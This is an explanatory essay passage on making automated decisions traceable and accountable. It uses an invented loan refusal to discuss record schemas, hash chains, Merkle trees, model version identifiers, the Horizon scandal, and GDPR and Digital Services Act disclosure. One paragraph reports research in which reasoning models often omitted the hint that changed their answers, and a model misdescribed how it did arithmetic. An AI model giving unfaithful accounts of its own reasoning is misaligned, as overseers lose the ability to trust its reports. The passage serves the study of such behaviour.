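Solozobov drew the criteria for this comparison from his own six groups, so his schema was bound to do best. The search supports the narrower claim that organisations have no ready-made format for all of this in one file, but it doesn't establish that they need one. Singh and colleagues point out that users can extend PROV, and a bank could combine PROV for its data with Open Policy Agent for its rules and join them by a shared identifier. A single record is easier to hand to an auditor, while separate records let each team keep its existing tools.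 Nobody has compared the two approaches on a real investigation.

Judging by the preprint, no one has run the schema at scale either. Solozobov took published speeds for five methods of making logs tamper-evident and estimated that his larger records would slow them down by a factor of 2 to 5 for lightweight records and 10 to 50 for full ones. He calls these figures extrapolations and plans a benchmark. Even at his most pessimistic estimate, a simple chain of linked records could take three full records a second, or about 260,000 a day, compared with the bank's 1,000 applications. Speed is therefore not a constraint for a loan department, but it is for systems that make 100,000 decisions a second, which is about the limit Solozobov gives for full records.

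The larger untested questions are whether people would fill in the fields honestly and whether the record would help an investigator find the cause of a bad decision sooner. Solozobov concedes that his schema could become a box-ticking exercise, like other documentation. He also excludes open-ended output from generative AI, so the schema does not cover a language model's summary of a loan file, which is one of the awkward cases for deciding what counts as a decision.

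### The refusal written out as a record

The refusal fits the schema best as two linked records, one for the rules engine's proposal and one for the officer's confirmation. The entries are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field group | Proposal, 14:06 | Confirmation, 14:09 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Income 2,300, from the vendor's payslip reader with its version name; credit history from the bureau; details from the form | The proposal; the payslip image, if the screen displayed it |
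| Logic | Scoring model and its version: 0.41. Rule: refuse below 0.45. Output: refuse | Human decision. Output: refuse |
| Connections to other systems | From the credit bureau and the vendor; to the officer's screen | From the proposal; to the program that sends letters |
| Quality | All inputs present; no alerts; high-risk decision | No alerts |
| Human judgement | No override | No override; officer's staff code, role and reason |
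| Time and integrity | Time, sequence number, link to previous record, full tier | The same |

Splitting the case into two records matters because Solozobov's schema would not require the bank to name the officer if it filed the whole case as one automated decision with no override. When she is the one deciding, the schema requires her identity and her reason at every tier. The two records also have separate times, so an investigator can tell that she took at most three minutes. The schema has no dedicated field for what was on her screen, so the bank has to list the payslip among her inputs, and its software should do that only if the image was actually displayed.

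Solozobov wants organisations to store personal data by default as a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the data. An auditor can use the hash to check that two systems had the same income figure, but she can't read the figure. In this case both systems had the same wrong figure, so the check would succeed and miss the error. Hashing also gives weak protection to a number like an income, because anyone could compute the hashes of all plausible incomes and look for a match. For data that auditors need to read, Solozobov proposes encryption, with a separate party holding the key. If the bank later has to erase the applicant's data, it destroys the applicant's key and keeps the rest of the record.

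Encryption does not determine who should see which part. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes deriving separate views from one common record. It argues against closing the gaps by keeping everything and opening it to everyone, since detailed logs expose customers and the staff who work with the system. With separate views, the applicant could see the income figure and its source, the vendor's engineers the image and the reading, and an auditor the officer's role and reason.

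### Why sampling breaks chains

Busy services produce so many spans that engineers often keep only a random fraction. This works well for spotting slow programs, but it can make a decision impossible to reconstruct, depending on which part of the system makes the random choice.

Suppose each of the six components keeps 10% of its records and chooses independently. A complete chain survives only if all six happen to keep the same application, which has a probability of

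0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. At 1,000 applications a day, the bank would have one complete chain about every 1,000 days. It might not notice, because the probability that at least one of the six records survives is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Nearly half of all applications would leave something in the archive, and almost none would leave enough. Raising the share to 90% would not cure it, since 0.9⁶ is only about 53%.

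If the first program decides once whether to keep the records and passes that decision on, the bank keeps one complete chain in ten, or about 100 a day at 1,000 applications. The Trace Context header contains a marker for passing on the decision.

There is still a 90% chance that the refused applicant's trace was not kept. A choice made at the start of a request cannot take account of the outcome, because the decision has not been made yet. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span to help with sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. All of them would be the same for an approval and a refusal. Some tracing systems instead hold all spans for a while and choose once the request has finished, which would let the bank keep every refusal. But the vendor finishes its part earlier, so it would also have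 to hold its spans until the bank told it which ones to keep.

At this pace, the simplest approach is to keep every decision record in full. A thousand 20-kilobyte records take up 20 megabytes a day, and adding a one-megabyte scan of every payslip would raise that to about a gigabyte. The bank can still sample its engineering traces however it likes, provided the decision records are separate.

### A chain that crosses thousands of firms

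The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in American shares and share options, is probably the largest attempt to link records across companies. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, needed nearly five months to publish their account of the crash. Exchanges and brokers kept records in different formats and with different identifiers, and the regulators had no single source that followed an order from customer to trade. The SEC proposed the audit trail less than three weeks after the crash and adopted a rule requiring it in July 2012.

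Under the SEC's proposal, which resembled distributed tracing, the first firm to receive an order would give it a unique identifier, and every later firm would pass the identifier on. Firms objected to rebuilding their trading systems, and in the final rule the SEC let each firm keep its own order numbers and had the processor of a central database link them. When broker A sends an order to broker B, A reports sending it and B reports receiving it. Both reports contain the same routing number and identify the two firms, the date and the security. The processor matches the reports to link A's order number to B's, and repeats this at each handover until it reaches the trade.

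Reports are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The processor returns any it can't match, and firms have until the third trading day to correct them. Firms also have to keep the clocks on their electronic systems within 50 milliseconds of NIST's official time, since otherwise a broker might appear to receive an order before anyone had sent it. Firms report every order because a regulator can't know beforehand which ones will matter, and the database takes in hundreds of billions of records on an ordinary trading day.

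It was slow and expensive to build. The first contractor missed its deadlines and was replaced in 2019 by a subsidiary of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central database to cost tens of millions of dollars a year to run, but by the mid-2020s annual budgets were around 200 million dollars or more. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding arrangement that let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025.

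The privacy dispute has been just as persistent. To follow one investor across several brokers, the system must link accounts that belong to the same person, and the original design required brokers to submit names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics objected that thieves could steal this database of every investor's trades and that officials could search it without suspecting any wrongdoing. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to submit social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In 2024 a group of investors sued, arguing that the collection amounted to an unconstitutional search. The next year the SEC also exempted brokers from submitting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. Regulators can still link one person's accounts through a coded identifier that brokers derive from the social security number, and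 they can ask the broker for the name when they need it. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called for a broader review in 2025. At the start of 2026 the trail was still operating, but its scope and funding were unsettled.

The central database shows that thousands of competing firms can produce linkable records without sharing an end-to-end identifier, as long as each pair of neighbouring firms agrees on a number for the handover. In the loan process, the bank can record that it sent payslip image 5512 to the vendor and received 2,300 in return, and require the vendor by contract to record the same two facts under the same number. The bank's record is useful even without the vendor's. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) observes that even a basic record that one organisation used another's service and passed the answer to a third can show an investigator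 where to look first.

The SEC could compel every securities firm to comply and could send back reports that didn't match, whereas a bank has only its contracts and may be a small customer of a large vendor. Even the SEC's authority was limited. Its audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, although the two regulators traced the crash in large part to one trader's automated selling of stock-index futures. A bank's contract likewise binds only its vendor, so if the vendor rents its model from another company, the bank should expect its chain of records to stop at the vendor unless the vendor's contract with that company includes the same duty to record each handover.

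## Whether the records can be trusted

Suppose the vendor accepts such a contract, and an investigator opens a complete file on the refusal with every handover linked. The file can still mislead her in four ways:

- Somebody altered a record afterwards, for instance by rewriting the officer's reason once the applicant had complained.
- Something happened that nobody recorded, such as a phone call in which a manager told officers to stop querying incomes.
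- A record names the wrong version of a component, as the bank's does for the payslip reader.
- Somebody deleted a record before anyone asked for it. If the vendor clears its logs after 30 days and the applicant complains on day 40, nobody can look up the reading.

Staff sometimes make records unreliable on purpose. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 of them said employees had pushed back against record-keeping or evaded it. One had seen people change data in bulk to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit. Sixteen per cent reported faults in their organisation's records, such as missing details. The respondents came from an online panel and described their own workplaces, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

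### Hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures

Solozobov's schema makes every decision record carry a cryptographic link to the one before it. The usual way to build that link is a hash chain. A hash function H always computes the same fingerprint from the same data. Changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. If r_i is the i-th record and h_i is the hash stored with it, then

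h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Each hash therefore depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every earlier record.

Suppose record 5,001 is the proposal to refuse the loan and record 5,002 is the officer's confirmation. If someone later changes the income in record 5,001 from 2,300 to 3,200, a checker who recomputes the hashes will find that h_5001 no longer matches. If the person who made the change also replaces h_5001, the mismatch will appear at record 5,002 instead, because that record's hash depends on h_5001. Removing a record from the middle of the chain also causes a mismatch.

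But an administrator who controls the whole log can alter one record and recompute every hash after it. The bank writes about 2,000 decision records a day, or 730,000 a year, and an ordinary computer could rebuild a year's chain in minutes. The administrator could also delete records from the end, because a shorter chain is still valid. Solozobov describes a similar limit in a well-known 1999 design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, which protects entries written before an intruder takes over the machine but cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards.

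The bank can make tampering detectable by sending the latest hash every evening to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor. The hash is a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the applicants. If anyone later alters or removes an earlier record, the recomputed chain will no longer lead to the auditor's hash. The administrator can still tamper with each day's records until that evening's deposit, so more frequent deposits leave less time for tampering.

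A chain is clumsy when the question concerns one record. To convince a court that the refusal belongs to a chain of a million records, the bank would have to hand over every later record too, with other applicants' details in them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this:

1. The bank hashes every record separately.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number.
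3. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains, and lodges the root with the auditor.

Reducing a million records to a single root takes 20 rounds of halving, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. To prove that the refusal is among them, the bank supplies the record and 20 hashes, one for each round. The court's expert hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with the remaining hashes. If the final result matches the auditor's root, the record was in the set. With a common hash function, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and contain nobody else's data. Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees in the public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The proof assumes that everyone checks against the same root, since a dishonest bank could keep two trees and show different ones to different people.

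Neither structure identifies who wrote a record. For that, the vendor can sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the vendor's key signed exactly this content. If the vendor signs "payslip image 5512, income 2,300", it can hardly deny the reading later unless it claims somebody stole the key, although the reading itself may still be wrong.

| Method | What a checker can establish | What remains open |
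|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The stored records and hashes fit together | Whether the keeper rebuilt the chain or cut off its end |
| Merkle tree | This record belongs to the set with this root | Whether the set is complete |
| Signature | The holder of this key vouched for this exact content | Whether the content is true, and who was using the key |
| Hash lodged outside | The records existed in this form when the outsider received the hash | What anyone did to them before that |

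No combination of these methods can show an event that nobody logged. If the officer's software fails to write her confirmation, the next record takes the next number and the chain stays intact. To notice the gap, the bank needs an independent count of the same events. If the letter program posted 412 refusals last month and the log holds 409 confirmations, three are missing. The vendor's invoice can provide such a count for payslip readings. These comparisons fail if both counts come from the same faulty program, and they cannot catch the manager's phone call, which left no other trace.

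### Version names and content-addressed identifiers

Suppose the bank's file gives the payslip reader's version as "reader-2". The vendor decides which model that name refers to, and switched it to a different model a week before the refusal. If the bank had put this record in a hash chain and lodged the hash with an auditor, the auditor could confirm that the record had not been changed, but could not tell from it which model read the payslip.

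*From Traceability to Justifiability*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, calls such a name a nominal reference, a label that people maintain by convention and that can stop matching what it names. The alternative is a content-addressed identifier, which is a hash of the thing itself. If the vendor had hashed the model's file of numbers and sent the hash with every reading, the hash would have changed on the day the model did. The bank could have found the date in its own records and listed the roughly 7,000 applications that the new model processed. It would still have had to establish that the new model misread payslips, for example by running the applicant's payslip through both versions if the vendor had kept the old one.

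Hashing only the model file can miss changes that affect a system's decisions. The vendor might leave the model untouched and change the standing instructions that specify which figure on a payslip counts as income. The preprint therefore calls for identifiers that cover everything that shapes behaviour, including the instructions, the tools a system can call, the sources it searches and its settings. Its author graded the documentation of 47 software delivery platforms and found none that produces such an identifier by default. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 instead give each configuration a fixed version number, with a movable pointer to the one in use. A fixed number is better than a name that can be reassigned, but a customer still depends on the platform to keep the number attached to the right configuration. In one system that the preprint describes, every hash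 in the release file was correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

### Whether outsiders can tell which model is running

The bank cannot compute the hash of the vendor's model because the vendor will not hand over the file. Customers of commercial AI services are normally in this position. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how much such customers can find out. It covered nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosting services that run models for others. It used only public documents and the ordinary programming interface (API) through which customers' software calls a model.

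None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering an API call was the one described in the company's safety evaluation, though seven published safety measurements. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

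OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, a model it released in 2025, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor could not tell from the report which dated version had produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by naming a fixed version that customers can call, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. Even when an API reply names a precise version, that is only the company's own statement about what it is running.

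These results show that a customer could not have ruled out a secret model swap, but they do not show that any company made one. One rater scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. Meta's API was only partly open during the study, so some of its low marks may reflect limited access.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply to the same model. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, published the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Another, Replicate, gives every version a content hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identifiers are practical, which seems right. They also claim that an evaluator who notes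 the hash can later verify that the host is serving an identical copy, but she can do so only if she has a way to check what the host actually loaded. An independent auditor with access to the host's machines could provide that check, as could processors that sign a statement of the software they are running.

Without such access, a customer can only test the model's behaviour. In August 2026 an unnamed model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) attributed it to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which proved correct when the developer's identity came out. The paper did not try to identify the variant of GLM-5.3. The bank already knows its vendor, so it needs to know the variant. Its morning test with fifty payslips is more useful because it measures the one ability the bank needs,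 though it would miss a change that affects only an unusual payslip layout.

Contracts may forbid even that. Six of the nine companies had terms that restricted benchmarking or building competing products, and Cohere's explicitly ruled out benchmarking. Such a clause is unlikely to be aimed at a bank checking its own supplier's accuracy, but the bank should get written permission. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. They also want companies to disclose any change to a deployed system's instructions, filters or routing, even when the model stays the same.

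### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was conventional software, not AI. It led to many hundreds of wrongful convictions because the Post Office and the courts treated its records as reliable.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches, using a supplier that became part of Fujitsu. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, used Horizon to record sales, payments and deliveries of cash, and it calculated how much money and stock the branch should hold. If a postmaster counted less than that, the accounts showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded that she pay the difference.

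Some of the shortfalls Horizon recorded never existed. In one case in October 2015, a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland sent £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The screen for accepting the delivery failed to close, so the person at the counter pressed the key again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, which made £24,000 appear to be missing.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Some senior and junior Post Office employees also knew, or should have known. Postmasters complained about Horizon almost from the start, but the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's figures. Prosecutors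 in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. Thousands more people were held responsible for losses that were not real.

Until 2000, a party in an English criminal case who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Postmasters were badly placed to find such evidence, because Fujitsu held the detailed audit data and only the Post Office could ask for it. Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Yorkshire, had repeatedly phoned the helpline about his unexplained losses. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he represented himself. In 2007 the judge found that the Horizon computer system had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000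 and went bankrupt.

A group of 555 postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the *Horizon Issues* judgment (2019) that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the early version of the system, some of these insertions could look as if the postmaster had made them. For much of Horizon's life, the logs recorded when the most privileged users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024.

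Better technology would have solved part of the problem. If Fujitsu had lodged a daily hash with an outside party, anyone who checked could have detected a later change to a stored transaction. A transaction that support staff inserted as a new entry would have been hashed like any other, so the software would also have had to record who really made it. The four entries of £8,000 would have passed every integrity check, because Horizon wrote them itself and nobody altered them. Fujitsu had given its audit files sequence numbers and protection against tampering, but comparing the entries with the sending branch's accounts, which showed one delivery, would have been more useful. Similarly, the payslip reader wrote the income of 2,300 in the loan file and nobody changed it, so even perfect integrity checks would only prove that the bank had preserved the mistake.

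The Post Office Horizon inquiry has published its findings on the human impact and on compensation, but has left most of the evidence about who knew what for later volumes. Williams wrote in July that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were "still some months away" (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The inquiry has warned that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 may be less robust than its chair first assumed. By 30 September 2026 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

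### Keeping records and erasing them

Castleton's case is an argument for keeping detailed records for a long time and letting the people they concern see them. But under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can ask them to erase it. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, ten respondents named privacy and consent rules as a barrier to recording information automatically.

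The two duties do not always clash, because the right to erasure doesn't apply where a law obliges the organisation to keep the data or where it needs the data for legal claims. The bank can therefore usually keep the file while the applicant could still sue over the refusal, or for as long as a statute requires. When these reasons eventually lapse, the bank has to remove personal data from a log designed to expose any removal. If it simply deletes record 5,001, nobody can recompute that record's hash, and an auditor cannot tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

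The usual compromise is to keep personal data out of the chain. The bank stores record r_i in an ordinary database, joins it to a random number s_i, and puts only the hash of the two into the chain:

c_i = H(r_i, s_i), and h_i = H(h_(i-1), c_i)

When a record is due for erasure, it deletes r_i and s_i. The chain still passes every check because it depends only on c_i, which is kept. Once the random number is gone, nobody can guess an income from its hash. Solozobov's proposal to encrypt the record and later destroy the key works the same way. Solozobov also notes that a proposed blockchain format for connected devices needs this kind of split, because its entries are permanent and the GDPR requires erasure.

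The method works only on copies the bank knows about. The applicant's income may survive in the vendor's log, in an officer's email or on a backup tape, and a forgotten backup of the key can make everything the bank thought it had erased readable again. The law is not entirely settled either. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, concluded in 2018 guidance on blockchains that such techniques come close to erasure but do not strictly amount to it, because some data remains.

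A dishonest bank could also use erasure as an excuse, destroying the key to an embarrassing record and calling it routine. An auditor could still prove that the record had existed, but not what was in it. The bank should therefore log each deletion separately, with the rule that required it and the person who authorised it, and suspend deletion for disputed cases.

That safeguard protects only people who know they have grounds for a dispute. Most of the 7,000 or so applicants whose payslips went through the changed model have no reason to suspect an error, so they will not complain. If the bank discovers the fault after erasing their files, it can still use the log to count the payslips the model processed, but it can't find out which applicants it should have approved.

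## Transparency: what to disclose, and to whom

The bank could keep a complete, linked and tamper-evident file on the refusal and still send the applicant only a two-line letter. Transparency begins when someone shares part of that file with someone else. It involves a discloser, an audience and a purpose, and it succeeds if the audience can use the information for that purpose. Sending the applicant the scoring model's source code would disclose a great deal but would not help her contest the refusal. An engineer testing the model might want that code and have no use for the letter.

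Williams and colleagues distinguish information people receive without asking ("push") from information they receive on request ("pull"), and place transparency mainly on the push side. The applicant needs both, because she can't ask about a payslip reader until she has been told it exists.

### Four audiences for one refusal

Information about a system describes how it works in general. It includes vendors' documentation for customers, model cards (short summaries of what a model is for and how it performed in tests), and public registers, such as those that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020 to list algorithms their city governments use. Information about a decision concerns one case. The applicant might learn from a register entry that software reads payslips at this bank and gets 1% of them wrong, but she would have to see her own file to learn that it misread hers.

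| Audience | Purpose | What the bank should provide | What would be of little use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | To spot a mistake and contest the refusal | The data about her that the bank used, where each item came from, what would have changed the result, and how to appeal | The model's formula |
| Case officer | To get the decision right before the letter goes out | The payslip beside the income figure, the gap between score and cut-off, and known weaknesses of the payslip reader | A trace of every program call |
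| Auditor | To check whether controls work across many cases | Complete decision records for a sample the auditor picks, test results, and how often officers reject the proposal | Cases the bank picked |
| Regulator | To establish who broke a rule and how many people it affected | The same records, the vendor contract, dates of changes, and a list of the 7,000 or so applications the changed model processed | A statement of the bank's values |

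The officer needs her information within the three minutes before she confirms the refusal, but the others can wait days or weeks. The applicant is the only one of the four who knows what she earns without looking it up, so showing her the figure of 2,300 is probably the bank's cheapest error check.

### Why an explanation may not give the real cause

A trace records what happened to the application, while an explanation gives the reasons for the refusal. The explanation usually comes from a separate method applied afterwards, and it can be wrong even when the trace is right.

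Software that explains credit scores typically compares the applicant with a reference person and divides the difference in score among the inputs. The explanation therefore depends on who the reference person is. Suppose each 100 euros of monthly income adds about 0.012 to the score, and an applicant's recorded income is 2,300 euros a month. Compared with an average applicant, who earns 2,400, her income lowers her score by only about 0.01, and something in her credit history may top the list of reasons. Compared with an average successful applicant, who earns 3,100, it lowers her score by about 0.10, and income probably comes first. Both calculations are correct, and the bank can choose either one without telling anyone.

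A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its own output, but that explanation is itself output from the same model. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

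In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced the steps a smaller Claude model used internally to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

If an investigator asks the payslip reader why it returned 2,300, it may reply that this was the net pay, even if that figure isn't on the page. She should treat the reply as a guess and test it, for example by covering the net pay line and running the image again. The bank can test its own explanation by changing one input at a time and rerunning the scoring model, but this won't show that the income figure was wrong.

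### The right to an explanation of one decision

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice largely settled the question in favour of explaining the individual result.

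A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency claimed trade secrecy. It gave CK only a score that showed very good credit standing and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that this information was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then rejected CK's application, saying the agency had done its duty, although the agency had supplied nothing further.

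When CK challenged the city's refusal, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. This included the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could verify this information, the expert also wanted the agency to produce scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

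The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

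The bank could easily write the kind of explanation the Court suggested. An income of 2,300 euros gave a score of 0.41, and an income of 3,200 would have given 0.52. If the score rises evenly in between, the 0.04 she needed to reach the cut-off corresponds to about 330 euros. The letter could read: "We used a monthly income of 2,300 euros. With about 2,630 euros and everything else the same, your score would have reached our cut-off." The applicant, who earns 3,200, would see the mistake at once. If the letter gave only "insufficient income" as the reason, it would be equally true, but she would probably believe it and miss the mistake.

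The income figure is the most helpful part of that letter for her, and she doesn't need the right to an explanation to get it. The Court pointed out that checking whether personal data are correct falls under the general right of access in the same article, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. The right to an explanation is certain to cover her case only if the decision counts as solely automated. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can count as such a decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

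The ruling leaves CK little means of checking that an explanation is true. She noticed that something was wrong because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. Had the agency sent her a plausible account that matched the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it, and it would have been up to an authority or a court to ask for the underlying records.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety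 or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it mostly covers decisions that fall outside the GDPR's right because an officer was meaningfully involved.

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply to lending, the applicant could therefore ask the bank for an explanation even if the officer had studied her file for an hour. But she might get only a description of the scoring model, because the bank could argue that the payslip reader, which only copies figures, isn't part of the high-risk system. The income figure seems better read as a "main element" of the decision, though courts have had little opportunity to rule on this.

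### Decision-level disclosure at scale

The EU already requires online platforms to disclose individual decisions on a very large scale. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy "without undue delay" to a public database. On 23 August 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms in the previous 180 days, or nearly 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 42% of the decisions as fully automated.

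According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, which describes the format, every statement must include:

- the restriction imposed, the countries where it applies and the date it starts
- the ground, which is either that the content is illegal or that it breaks the platform's own terms, with an explanation
- one category from a fixed list, such as scams or self-harm
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, in up to 5,000 characters of free text
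- how the platform came to look at the content, for instance through a user's notice or on its own initiative
- whether it detected the content automatically, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated

Platforms may add more specific keywords and a link to the clause of the terms that the user broke. There is no field for the software that made the decision, its version or the outcome of an appeal. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, platforms must remove personal data, and the database does not hold the content itself. Statements remain searchable for six months and downloadable for 18, after which the Commission archives them.

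If banks had to file loan refusals in this format, the applicant's record would list the bank's lending policy as the ground, "insufficient income" as the facts and "partly automated" as the method. Every entry would be accurate, but the rule against personal data would exclude the figure of 2,300, the only item that could reveal the mistake.

Researchers have learned a good deal about patterns in platforms' decisions. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across the European Economic Area. Studying patterns across many decisions suits distributed systems. *Outside the Black Box* describes a school of thought that treats a platform's decisions as the product of many interacting parts and prefers continuous data on the platform's behaviour to an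 explanation of any one algorithm.

The most useful findings have come from comparing the database with other sources. Since July 2025 large platforms have also had to publish their totals in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements. The counts below cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms.

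| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

The pairs should roughly match, but only Facebook's do. X filed its statements with a median delay of about 31 days and marked nearly all of them as not automated, although it had often acted on the content almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their own reports but did not mark a single statement as fully automated. A user who relied on these statements could easily be wrong about whether a machine had judged her post. The comparison doesn't show which source is right, or whether a platform misled anyone or merely counted differently.

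Nobody can tell from the database whether a given decision was correct, because it doesn't include the post. The reasons platforms give are also often uninformative. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. The Commission's front page lists "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" as the most frequent category. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, judged that the database falls short of its aims of transparency, scrutiny and monitoring illegal content.

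Ranucci and colleagues argue that the format is partly at fault for these vague labels, which critics usually blame on the platforms. The optional keywords under "other violation" include nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't allow, which overlap with other categories. Since every banned scam also breaks the platform's terms, a moderator who removes one can truthfully label it either a scam or an "other violation". Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the terms of 31 services into the categories. It too used "other violation" more than any other label, but it agreed poorly with the study's single human reader, so the overlap in the published format is the stronger evidence. A bank could make the same mistake by listing both "does not meet lending criteria" and "income too low" as reasons for refusing a loan.

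### Whether more disclosure brings more accountability

Demands for disclosure usually rest on an argument with four premises:

1. The organisation discloses accurate information about what it did.
2. The audience receives the information and can understand it.
3. With it, the audience can tell whether the organisation acted properly.
4. The audience can impose consequences, or can take the matter to someone who can.

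If all four premises hold, the organisation has to answer for its conduct. More disclosure directly helps only with the first, and it can make the second harder to meet.

The overload objection concerns the second premise. Nobody can read 21 million statements a day, and a 30-page letter would help the applicant less than the three lines above. Defenders of disclosure can reply that software reads the statements and that different audiences can receive different amounts. The work of Trujillo and colleagues supports this reply for researchers, although they had to correct formatting errors before making some of the comparisons. The reply is of little help to the individual user, who depends on the quality of her own statement.

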